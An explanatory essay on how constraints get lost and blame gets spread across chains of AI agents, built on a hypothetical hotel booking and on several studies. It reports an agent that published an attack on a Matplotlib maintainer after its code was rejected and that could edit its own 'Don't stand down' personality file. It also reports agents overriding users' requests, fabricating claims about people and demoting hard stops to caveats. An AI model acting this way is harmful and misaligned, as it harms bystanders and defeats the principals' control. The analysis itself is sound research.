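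Rauba and colleagues anticipate the objection that models do not rationally pursue self-interest. They reply that developers train models to optimise an objective, so the assumption of rational self-interest fits models better than it fits people. But a model trained with rewards does not necessarily want rewards afterwards. The miner's bonus works because the miner wants money when choosing how hard to work, and nothing comparable can be offered to B. The same model will bargain for a hotel or for a guest, depending on its instructions, and it gains nothing by taking the first offer or by turning "must" into "preferred".

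If a model has no stable interests, the economic theory applies to the companies instead. Commission influences the people at the travel company who decide how B ranks hotels, and the theory works quite well for them. A supervising agent can set rules for its subordinates, but A can't set rules for C because it has no authority over C.

### The Matplotlib case

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun, whose owner was then unknown, harmed Scott Shambaugh by publishing an attack on him. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project requires a human who understands any new code to take part in submitting it, and Shambaugh had rejected a contribution from the agent. The agent's post claimed that he felt threatened and wanted to protect a "little fiefdom", according to The Decoder's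 *An AI agent got its code rejected*. Shambaugh described the incident on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

Shambaugh had to work from the traces the agent left in public. It was active day and night for 59 hours on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the attack came 8 hours in. This was good evidence that no person was typing, but as Shambaugh acknowledged on The Shamblog, somebody could still have ordered the attack. The agent's own statements did not help, because it wrote that "MJ" had deployed it, and MJ was the agent's own name.

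The operator then came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. In the statement that The Shamblog published, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and described giving the agent very little guidance. A typical reply to the agent's messages was "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did. A file in plain English defined the agent's personality and included the line "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when that line had appeared.

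Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. These are one person's estimates, and no outsider can verify the operator's story. Still, they show that knowing the operator's name would not have been enough to explain the attack. Shambaugh would have had someone to complain to, but he still would not have known whether the agent had followed an order, acted out a personality that its operator wrote, or changed its behavior after editing its own file.

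### Requiring agents to disclose their principals

Shambaugh called for rules that would let people trace an agent to its operator, and a US court ruling has since added another reason for them. Techdirt reported that in August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that, under the national hacking law, a person accesses a computer, not the AI tool they use, but it is difficult to work out who that person is.

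*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents should have to identify themselves and their principals to the platforms they use. In return, platforms would disclose which agents they admit or block, and why. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* goes further and calls for a publicly named person who authorised what the agent may do and remains answerable for it.

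If such a rule covered every agent in Ana's chain, and A passed the information on, Ana would learn that C acts for the hotel, which is most of what she needs to know about C. She would also learn that B acts for the travel company, which might wrongly reassure her, because a travel company sounds like an adviser. She would still not know that hotels pay for their place in the ranking. Pattison and colleagues worry about agents that serve the platforms that own them, but the disclosure they propose covers only website access, not commissions.

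A more useful rule would require B to state who pays the travel company for a booking, how much, and whether the payment affects the ranking. Ana might not act on these facts, since information without a guarantee did not help the buyers in Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's experiment. Her agent may be better able to use them. If B sent the commission on every hotel in a standard form, A could re-rank the whole list to remove the commission's influence, which few human customers would bother to do.

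The main objection concerns privacy. People can browse much of the web anonymously, and someone using an agent to find a clinic, or a hotel to hide in from a violent partner, has good reason to stay anonymous. Pattison and colleagues reply that where users could have acted anonymously, their agents should by default identify themselves only as authorised, without naming anyone. This would keep Ana anonymous while she compares hotels, and she has to give her name to book one anyway.

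The same reply would have been of little use to Shambaugh, since it would only have confirmed his suspicion that somebody had authorised MJ Rathbun. A possible compromise is for a trusted body to hold the operator's name and release it for good cause, much as the police can trace a car's owner from its number plate but passers-by cannot. But an operator who runs an agent on a private computer can leave out the credential, so the rule would work only if websites turned away agents without one.

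Individuals also have a much stronger case for anonymity than businesses do. A traveller may have reason to fear being identified, while a travel company that offers its services to the public has no comparable reason to hide that it runs B or that hotels pay it. A disclosure rule could therefore let Ana withhold her name but require the company to reveal its commission.

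## What agents do not pass on to one another

Information is *withheld* when an agent or the company behind it has it and keeps it back. The travel company knew about its commission and had a commercial reason not to tell Ana. A had no reason to hide from B that Ana's room must be refundable, but A left this out of its message even though B needed it, so the information was *lost*. C's "flexible" could be an example of either. The hotel may have chosen a vague word deliberately, or C may have shortened a longer description of the rate without registering the difference.

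Ana cannot tell whether information was withheld or lost, because either way she gets a room she can't cancel and no explanation. But the two problems need different remedies. A rule requiring the travel company to disclose its commission would not have stopped A from writing "preferred", and a better message from A would not have revealed the commission.

### Opacity in the A2A protocol

Agents withhold some information from one another by design. The official A2A specification lists "opaque execution" as a guiding principle, meaning that agents collaborate using the abilities they declare and the information they exchange, and do not need to share their internal thoughts, plans or tools. In April 2025, Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* likewise described how agents would collaborate without sharing memory, tools or context. The first stable version of the protocol followed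 in March 2026, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that companies already use it in production.

If B and C used A2A, B would first read C's *Agent Card*, a file in which the hotel describes what its agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. B would then send C a *message* asking for three nights. C could open a *task*, which has an identification number and a status such as "working", "input required" or "completed", and would return its offer as an *artifact*, A2A's term for a finished piece of work. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the agent that delegates a task does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. B would therefore learn that C had finished and was offering a "flexible" room at €140 a night, but not which cancellation terms C had looked up, what the hotel had instructed C to do, or whether C had consulted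 another agent.

The A2A project's page gives security and intellectual property as the designers' reasons for this opacity. Caballar and Stryker, in *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, add data privacy. These are good reasons. A hotel does not want a travel company to read its pricing rules or the lowest price it would accept. C's memory may contain other guests' details, and a list of its tools would help an attacker. Opacity also protects Ana, since an agent that could read A's memory might find out the most she is willing to pay. If the standard forced companies to open their records to strangers, many would probably refuse to connect their agents.

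The protocol allows agents to be open but does not require it. As O'Reilly notes, an agent may choose to reveal some of its reasoning. C could attach the full cancellation terms to its offer, and B could state its commission.

A therefore has only the information B discloses, and Ana has only what A passes on to her. Some details of the A2A specification limit her view further. An Agent Card need not name the organisation that provides the agent. An agent may answer a simple request with a single message and never create a task. If it does create one, it determines which messages to keep in the task's history, and the specification warns against relying on messages to deliver critical information. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the protocol, describes the exchange between agents as "structured, observable". That description is accurate for the two agents taking part, but neither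 Ana nor A takes part in the exchange between B and C.

Opacity does not explain what happened to Ana's "must", however. B could read every word that A sent it.

### How a requirement becomes a caveat

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested whether a requirement survives a handoff when the first agent has understood it correctly. In each test, a reviewer with access to all the documents identified a *blocker*, an unmet condition that rules out an action until somebody resolves it. A model then turned the finding into a handoff, such as a summary or a plan. Finally, an executor that could see the handoff and the goal, but not the full policy, chose an action from a fixed list.

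In one example, the task was to send out a summary of a supplier's documents before a deadline, but the security approval was missing. The handoff described the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

Sun and colleagues describe a blocker using four fields. Ana's condition can be described with the same four, but A's message to B included only one of them.

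| Field | Supplier summary | Ana's booking | In A's message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not send | Do not book | No, A made it a preference |
| Prerequisite | Security approval | The room is refundable | Yes |
| Authority | Whoever can approve | Ana | No |
| Fallback | Request approval | Look further, or ask Ana | No |

The researchers call a blocker *deactivated* if the handoff drops it, reduces it to a caveat, or leaves out what the next agent needs to act on it. The main comparison had 1,296 runs with six model configurations, and the reviewer had found the blocker in every run.

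| What the writer did with the blocker | Deactivated | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Carried it over directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it over several hops | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out ("ownership deferral") | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited an earlier case as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
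| Compressed it but kept the fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Compression damaged more handoffs than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions. This may be because a summary only leaves things out, while ownership deferral can give the executor what looks like permission. In one of the paper's illustrations, an old note comes to look like authorisation.

These percentages do not show how often ordinary agents lose a requirement. The researchers chose how the writers altered the blocker, and one model produced the "several hops" in a single response. The executors were also told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let caveats stop them, so an executor that went ahead after reading a caveat was following instructions. In the recorded runs of Shekkizhar and colleagues, agents often dropped or altered their principals' constraints when delegating, which is better evidence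 that such losses happen without prompting.

The choice of model also made a large difference. Across all conditions, DeepSeek V4 Pro without extended reasoning deactivated 70.4% of blockers. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning deactivated 2.9% in a smaller set of additional tests. GPT-5.4 did worse with extended reasoning, at 17.6%, so extended reasoning does not reliably reduce deactivations.

### A good result from a damaged handoff

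Sun and colleagues then tested repairs on 64 of the handoffs, giving each to two executors. Without repair, the executors recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. When the researchers restored all four fields, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero. The repair also replaced the handoff's recommended action with the safe fallback, so some of the improvement may come from better advice.

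Another comparison, with newly written handoffs, is closer to Ana's case. Adding only the prerequisite lowered the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% with no repair to 73.4%. Adding only a label that marked the condition as a stop lowered it to zero. A's phrase "refundable preferred" resembles the handoff with only the prerequisite, because B could see what the condition was about but not that it was binding. The word "must" would probably have helped B more than a paragraph about Ana's wish for a refundable room.

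The researchers also left the damaged handoffs unchanged but told the executors to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs were still deactivated. Someone who looked only at the executors' actions would have concluded that the handoffs were fine.

If D had asked Ana before paying for a non-refundable room, she would have refused and D would not have paid. But B would still be working from "refundable preferred" and might well offer her another non-refundable room. If the hotel that paid the most commission had happened to offer free cancellation, Ana would have received exactly what she asked for, even with the faulty handoff. Users who judge agents by results will therefore underestimate how often handoffs go wrong, and may trust the same chain with something more important.

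### Eight lives and a 300-character note

Ana told A what she required, but agents also have to pass on what they work out for themselves. Liu (2026) studied this in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. Each attempt at a game is called a *life*, and a player can earn up to five marks per life.

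Players who knew nothing averaged between 1.1 and 2.2 marks, depending on the model. When the game's designer gave them the rules in a note of at most 300 characters, they averaged at least 4.6 with every model. A note of that length could therefore hold everything a player needed.

Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered all of them with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain received only a 300-character note from the one before. The starting position changed with every life, so passing on a winning sequence of moves was useless. All six models learned less in the chain. Compared with the single agent, the chain's gain over an uninformed player was 19% smaller for GPT-6 Astra, 48% smaller for GPT-5.6 Luna, and in between for the other four models. For most models, a chain of eight agents did about as well as one agent did in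 four lives.

Two further chains helped show where the loss occurred. In one, each new agent received the complete record of all earlier lives. These agents did about as well as the single agent on the games where the original chain had lost most, so changing agents did no harm in itself. In the other, the next player still got only a 300-character note, but the note's writer could consult the complete record as well as the previous note. This recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, the two strongest models, and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra.

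Those figures may overstate how well the remedy works, because they come from the ten games in which each model's chain had lost the most marks. Choosing the worst games partly selects for bad luck, which would not recur in a new run. But across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost, or about 61%. Summarising summaries seems to cause most of the loss, at least for strong models in games like these.

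According to Liu, a note contains only what its writer has understood. An agent leaves out observations it can't make sense of, so a later agent that could have understood them never sees them. Asking the writers to record evidence, or to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference. Longer notes helped. GPT-6.1 Sol's average on its ten worst games rose from 1.65 marks to 3.83 when the limit went from 300 characters to 1,500, presumably because the writer had room for observations it could not yet explain.

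The meaning of "flexible" could get lost in this way. Suppose the word always means at this hotel that guests can change their dates but can't get a refund. One booking might not reveal this, since most guests never cancel. If B keeps only a short note after each booking, and bases each note on the last one, it may book hundreds of rooms there without working out what C means by the word.

### How losses add up along a chain

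A simple formula describes how the risk grows with the number of handoffs. Suppose each handoff has a probability ε of losing a particular piece of information. The information survives one handoff with probability 1 − ε and survives *k* handoffs with probability (1 − ε)^*k*. The probability of losing it somewhere along the way is therefore

1 − (1 − ε)^*k*

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses this formula with ε = 0.03, which gives a loss of 14.1% after five handoffs and 26.3% after ten. A straight chain of four agents has three handoffs, so the loss would be 8.7%.

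The 3% figure is only illustrative. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) estimates from recorded test runs that at least 93.9% of handoffs keep the delegated work in line with its purpose. A loss of 6.1% per handoff would compound to about 47% over ten handoffs, but the paper's method tends to exaggerate the loss, so 47% is closer to an upper bound than a prediction.

The experiments give good reason to doubt the formula's assumption that ε is the same at every handoff. In one of Sun and colleagues' comparisons, a light summary with one hop deactivated 25% of blockers. At a constant rate, two hops would deactivate 44%, but the two-hop summary deactivated all of them. The extra hop may not be the reason, because the format and framing of the summaries also changed. But if format and framing can move the loss from 25% to 100%, a single value of ε is no use to someone who doesn't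 know how the agents write their handoffs.

Losses also depend on the difficulty of the task. In the games that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve alone within two lives, its chain lost almost nothing (0.03 marks). In those that took it more than four lives, or that it never solved, the chain lost about a full mark. An average can hide such differences in risk. If half of all requests have a 6% chance of loss at each handoff and the other half have none, the average is 3%. After ten handoffs, 23% of all requests have gone wrong, slightly fewer than the formula predicts, but the share among the difficult half is 46%. A low average therefore doesn't mean that the risk is low for a traveller with an unusual condition.

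The formula also assumes that losses at different handoffs are independent. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives an upper limit on the chance of at least one failure that holds without this assumption, which is the sum of the chances at each handoff. For ten handoffs at 3%, that limit is 30%. The chance is lowest, at 3%, if the handoffs always fail together. The formula's 26.3% is near the top of this range, so it overstates the risk to any single piece of information when failures tend to coincide.

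But real summaries drop related items in groups, as *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* acknowledges. A summary that omits Ana's refund condition could easily also omit "ask me first", the instruction that might have saved her. Information can also weaken by degrees, which the formula ignores. Once "must" has become "preferred", B can more easily trade the condition away for a better price.

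Finally, the formula assumes that every loss is permanent. In Liu's games, a fact that one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated correctly was also correct in the next note 89% of the time, and a missing fact appeared in the next note 14% of the time. If those rates held steady, the notes would settle at about 56% of the facts. In the experiment they levelled off at 50%, whereas the formula predicts a decline towards zero. But the players could rediscover a rule by playing, and B can't find out what Ana requires by searching for hotels. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) similarly proves, for a simple mathematical model, that a chain that only relays a signal over imperfect links always weakens it, and that intermediate agents help only if they add new evidence. New evidence about Ana's condition would have to come from asking her or A, so unless somebody asks, its loss is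 permanent, as the formula assumes.

### Getting the "must" through

Ana's requirement disappeared at the first handoff, so a shorter chain would not have preserved it. The chain's length mattered afterwards, because each later agent worked from what the previous one had sent and had no reason to suspect that a word had changed.

One remedy is a structured handoff, in which the sender fills in fixed fields instead of writing a sentence. A could mark the refund as required, name Ana as the only person who can waive it, and tell B to ask her if it finds nothing suitable. A2A messages can already carry structured data, and an Agent Card can list which extensions to the standard an agent supports. A could choose to deal only with booking agents that support an extension for binding conditions. The travel companies would first have to agree on what "refundable" means, including the deadline and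 whether the guest gets money or a voucher. Once they had, C would have to fill in the same field, which would prevent a vague answer but not a false one.

The experiments had different results on whether structure helps. When Sun and colleagues' writers compressed a blocker but kept its fields, they deactivated 27.8% of blockers, and no executor chose a forbidden action. Liu found that a structured ledger made no improvement at 300 characters (1.57 marks, against 1.65 for an ordinary note). The writers in the first experiment had the blocker in front of them, while many of Liu's had not yet worked out the rules and so could not record them in any format. A knew Ana's condition, so the first, more encouraging result is the relevant one for her.

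A form also records only the details its designers thought to include. Suppose Ana wants a refundable room because her father is ill and she may have to cancel on the day of arrival. A hotel that gives refunds only up to a week before arrival would satisfy a field marked "refundable" but would not meet her need.

Ana's own words would cover that case. Liu recommends keeping the full record and writing every summary from it. This works well inside one company, but when several are involved, each has good reasons to keep its part of the record private. Ana's instruction is not a trade secret of the hotel or the travel company, so A can attach it to every handoff and ask each agent to pass it on unchanged, without anyone else having to reveal anything.

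Sending Ana's full message could compromise her privacy, because it might reveal to the hotel how much she can spend or how badly she needs the room. A should therefore send "must be refundable up to the day of arrival" and leave out her father and her budget. Choosing what to leave out is again a kind of summary, and A could get it wrong, but A is the only agent that can check with Ana before sending it.

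Checks along the way would reduce the risk further. If every agent compared its work with Ana's sentence and caught half of the errors, the loss over ten handoffs at 3% each would fall from 26.3% to 14.0%, by the formula in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*. D would need the hotel's actual cancellation terms as well as Ana's sentence to make that comparison. If C had sent only the word "flexible", D would have to ask for the terms before it paid.

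## Which agent caused the outcome

Even if Ana had complete records from all four companies and could read every handoff, she would still have to work out which agent caused the bad booking, because all four made mistakes. The usual starting point, in law and in everyday life, is the *but-for test*. An event passes the test, and is called a *but-for cause*, if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test works well when only one thing goes wrong. If the only mistake had been D paying the hotel twice, D's mistake would clearly have caused Ana to lose the second payment.

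### Where the but-for test fails

When two causes are each sufficient for an outcome, neither passes the but-for test. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example of two companies that dump 100 kg and 60 kg of pollutant into a river and kill the fish. If it takes 120 kg to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If 50 kg is enough, neither is, because the other company's pollutant would have killed the fish anyway.

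The but-for test also fails when one cause pre-empts another. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it before Billy's would have. The test doesn't count her throw as a cause, because the bottle would have broken anyway, but hardly anyone would doubt that she broke it. Automated decisions can have the same structure. In an example from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), Alice is refused a loan because of her gender before anyone checks her credit. The credit check would also have led to a refusal, so the test doesn't count the discrimination as a cause.

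With omissions, the test tends to find too many causes. Suppose a homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, the neighbour does not water the flowers, and they die. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, point out that the flowers would have lived if either the weather or the neighbour's behaviour had been different, yet philosophers disagree about whether the neighbour's inaction was a cause. The test would also count the postman's failure to water them. D's failure to check the terms is a similar omission. Either a check by D or a phone call from the hotel's receptionist would have saved Ana, so the test counts both omissions as causes.

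### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual cause*, a cause of one particular event, that handles pre-emption. In Halpern's 2015 version, an investigator applies the but-for test and may hold some other facts as they really were. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If the investigator holds that fact fixed, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw, so Suzy's throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whatever Billy does.

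The formal version needs a model *M*, which consists of variables (such as "Suzy throws") and equations for how some of them depend on others, and a context *u*, which fixes the background circumstances. The event *X* = *x* is an actual cause of the outcome φ if three conditions hold:

1. *X* = *x* and φ both happened.
2. There is a set *W* of other variables, with actual values *w*, and an alternative value *x*′ such that (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ. In words, if *X* had been *x*′ and everything in *W* had stayed as it was, φ would not have happened.
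3. No smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions.

*X* may combine several events, and the third condition removes irrelevant ones. Without it, throwing a rock and sneezing would together count as a cause of the broken bottle. A but-for cause is the simplest case, a single event with *W* empty. In the river example where 50 kg is enough, neither company's dumping is a cause by itself, but the two together are, so each is *part of a cause*. Halpern remarks that such parts often correspond to what people ordinarily call causes.

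Halpern also proves that deciding whether even a single event is an actual cause is NP-complete. The work can therefore grow very fast with the number of variables, but a case with only four faults is small enough to work out on paper.

### Degrees of responsibility in Ana's booking

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an event is to being decisive for an outcome. They define the event's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so *k* = 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. An event that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

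In Ana's case, let *a* stand for A's writing "preferred", *b* for B's ranking hotels by commission, *c* for C's word "flexible", and *d* for D's failure to check. Suppose that without the commission B would have chosen a hotel with a refundable room, and that D would have stopped the payment if it had compared the hotel's terms with Ana's own words. Either *a* or *c* was enough to get the unsuitable room past B. Having read "preferred", B would have accepted a room that C openly described as non-refundable. Having read "flexible", B would have thought the condition met even if A had written "must". The bad booking therefore occurs when

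*b* AND (*a* OR *c*) AND *d*

| Fault corrected | Does the bad booking still happen? | Other corrections needed (*k*) | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: "preferred" | Yes, because of *c* | 1 | 1/2 |
| *b*: commission | No | 0 | 1 |
| *c*: "flexible" | Yes, because of *a* | 1 | 1/2 |
| *d*: no check | No | 0 | 1 |

Only B's and D's faults are but-for causes, so D, which merely failed to check, scores twice as high as A, which changed Ana's instruction. A's score is low only because C also made a mistake. If C had plainly written "non-refundable", A's fault would have been a but-for cause with a degree of 1, even though A would have done the same thing.

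The degree of responsibility depends too heavily on other agents' conduct to measure blame, and Chockler and Halpern do not intend it to. Their definition leaves out intentions, and they define a separate degree of blame that takes account of what an agent could have known. The degrees of responsibility are not shares of the loss either. They add up to 3 in this case, and dividing the €420 in proportion to them would charge D's company €140 and A's only €70.

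Chockler and Halpern based their formula on the original Halpern–Pearl definition, which lets an investigator change other facts as well as hold them fixed. Under the modified definition, *b* and *d* are causes and *a* and *c* are parts of one joint cause. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) adapts the formula by dividing 1 by the total number of events in the cause and facts held fixed, which gives the same four scores. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) treats 1/(*k* + 1) as inapplicable under the modified definition, because *k* counts changes that the definition does not allow. Lawyers can also use the NESS test, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares with the structural approach. A NESS cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. All four faults pass, since *a*, *b* and *d* were sufficient together, and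 so were *b*, *c* and *d*.

Companies that want to avoid scrutiny could also exploit the formula. If ten agents each do something that would have been enough to cause the harm, none is a but-for cause and each has a degree of responsibility of only 1/10. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this effect *attribution laundering*. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proposes methods under which an agent at least cannot lower its degree by increasing the number of its own actions that would have to change. It also identifies two further properties that the modified definition often violates in a simulated card game. Correcting for these violations changed the players' degrees, and the largest total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on the method.

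### How the scores depend on the model

The equation for Ana's booking rests on assumptions about what happened inside B and C, and other assumptions are just as plausible.

| Assumption | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either wording was enough | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| B never read C's description | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C wrote "flexible" because B asked for "preferred" | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
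| Commission and unchecked payments are normal | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the second row, B sees that a refund is only preferred, so it doesn't read the cancellation wording. B would have read and misunderstood "flexible" only if A had written "must". A's slip therefore pre-empts C's, as Suzy's rock pre-empts Billy's, and C's slip is not a cause. To show that *a* is a cause, an investigator imagines that A wrote "must" and holds fixed the fact that "flexible" did not mislead B. No other fact has to change, so the degree is 1. Chockler and Halpern note that someone might reject such a scenario as unreasonable, since in the bottle case it requires the accurate Billy to miss. Without that scenario, the degree would be 1/2.

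In the third row, C is assumed to adapt its language to the request, so it would have stated the terms plainly if B had insisted on a refund. Correcting A's wording would then have corrected C's as well, so *a* becomes a but-for cause. Under the original definition *c* keeps its 1/2, but under the modified one it isn't part of any cause. Rosenberg and Glymour, reviewing Halpern's book *Actual Causality*, object to results like this with the example of a gang leader who orders an obedient gang to join in a murder. Everyone shoots at once, and any one shot would have killed the victim. By the modified definition only the leader is a cause of the death, which they find morally intolerable. They allow that the result makes sense for machines, where it identifies the component to replace. AI agents resemble both cases in part. An engineer would be right to fix A first, but Ana would not accept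 that the hotel's misleading word had nothing to do with her loss.

The last row applies the idea of normality, which Halpern and Hitchcock use to deal with omissions. Roughly, an event counts as a cause only if the imagined alternative is at least as normal as what happened. If flowers die because nobody watered them, a neighbour who promised to do so is a cause, but the postman is not. Commission is common in the travel trade. If payment agents also usually pay without reading the terms, then the alternatives in which B ignores commission or D checks the terms are less normal than what happened, so *b* and *d* are no longer causes. Faithful handoffs and honest descriptions are still normal, so *a* and *c* are causes, which is almost the opposite of the earlier verdict on the four faults.

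If "normal" means what companies owe their customers rather than what companies usually do, *b* and *d* become causes again. Halpern and Hitchcock see this flexibility as an advantage, because it explains how people who agree on the facts can disagree about the cause. Rosenberg and Glymour are more sceptical, arguing that one version of the normality condition would stop even Suzy's throw from counting as a cause unless the investigator declares it normal for Billy to miss.

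The research behind the definitions acknowledges this sensitivity. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) calls the choice of variables a powerful tool that investigators can abuse, and *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) urges them to justify the model they choose. A hotel's lawyer would prefer the second row of the table, while a card issuer's lawyer would prefer the fourth.

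But the choice has limits. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that once an investigator has chosen suitable variables, there should be an objective fact about which equations connect them. The travel company could check B's trace to see whether B read C's description, and could run B again to test whether it would have accepted a room openly listed as non-refundable.

The evidence is mixed on whether any of these scores matches what people think. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments in which Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how people assigned responsibility within groups better than a simple counterfactual test did. However, Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 study of tasks with a sequence of decisions, in which no formal measure consistently agreed with human judgments. Delegation chains are more like these tasks than like the group experiments.

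### Poor results without a faulty step

All of this assumes there are faults to correct. Reid and colleagues observe that some outcomes have no single point of failure, because agents can behave together in ways that none of them does alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about safety, that agents may carry out an unethical task as a group even when each is well trained.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which each of nine agents could send a request to resource A, send one to resource B, or wait. The group completed all eight of its jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. In a test with 24 groups, giving the agents in a group different numbers hardly changed the total number of requests to A (158 of 216, compared with 160 otherwise). But it changed how the choices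 were mixed within groups, and nine groups completed every job.

Suppose all nine agents in a group choose A and the group fails, even though A was the right choice for at least six of them. Two agents would have to switch for the group to succeed, so each agent's choice becomes decisive once one other agent has switched, which gives it a degree of 1/2. The formula therefore counts all nine as equal causes and doesn't identify the agents that should have chosen differently.

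*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied a situation closer to ordinary use, in which several people's agents share something that cannot satisfy everyone. Its 77 scenarios covered four simulated settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to merge code before a release, patients who need urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups arranging a meal or a trip. In each setting, the study compared a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent.

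Teams did worse than single agents in every setting, even when their agents could exchange messages. With Claude Opus 5, the team achieved 30% of the best possible value on the computing budget, while the single agent achieved 64%. On the code release, the team achieved 81% and the single agent 92%. The team gave 70.5% of urgent patients a successful appointment, and the single agent gave 84.3% one. In the group orders and bookings, single agents honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did.

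The group orders show how this can happen without any agent being clearly at fault. One user might ask for only a side dish, or to eat early because of a medication schedule. In 94% to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request. But the request reached that agent's context, the text its model could read, in time in only 47% to 67% of those runs. Teams met the request in 56% to 68% of runs when it had arrived in time and in 19% to 36% when it had not. When it arrived late, the agent that placed the order had not seen it, even though the sender had sent it.

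The researchers then reran failed orders with different safeguards. Letting only one lead agent check out made almost no difference. The most useful safeguard was a software check, built into the platform rather than any agent, that blocked the purchase until the buying agent had read its messages. With this check, 73.1% of the failed runs succeeded when rerun with Opus 5 and 62.3% with Sonnet 5, compared with 45.5% and 30.3% when nothing changed.

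The trouble with the computing budget was largely inaction. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for setting priorities. Adding a lead agent to do this improved results at every team size. Almost every idle agent might be a cause under the but-for test, just as everyone who failed to water the flowers might be.

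The agents in these experiments may still have been at fault. In the group orders, between 65% and 77% of team runs included at least one edit that overrode a user's request, and more than half of the Claude runs contained a fabricated claim about somebody. Paliskara and colleagues could not establish that either behaviour caused the poor results. They also used Claude Opus 5, one of the two Claude models in the test, to identify the fabrications, and did not compare its judgments with human ones. A single shared agent is not a realistic solution for Ana, because she and the hotel want different things and neither would let the other's agent decide.

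### System accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguishes two kinds of accident in industrial plants. In a *component failure accident*, one failure leads to others in an expected order. In a *system accident*, several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. System accidents are most likely where the parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in.

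Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room made it seem closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water. The group orders have a similar gap between one agent sending a message and the other reading it.

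Ana's booking looks less like a system accident. Its four steps happened in a known order, and a hotel payment can wait a minute while D reads the terms. Perrow's theory would apply better to a market where thousands of agents reserve and release the same rooms within seconds. System accidents also usually involve some failures, however small, whereas none of the nine agents that choose resource A individually makes an error.

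### Whether "which agent did it?" has an answer

Which agent caused the outcome of Ana's booking depends on why someone is asking. B and D are the agents whose correction alone would have saved her money, but A and C are the ones that misdescribed something. Halpern and Pearl accept in *Causes and Explanations* that the choice of variables depends partly on what the model is for, so an engineer and an insurer may reasonably reach different answers from the same records.

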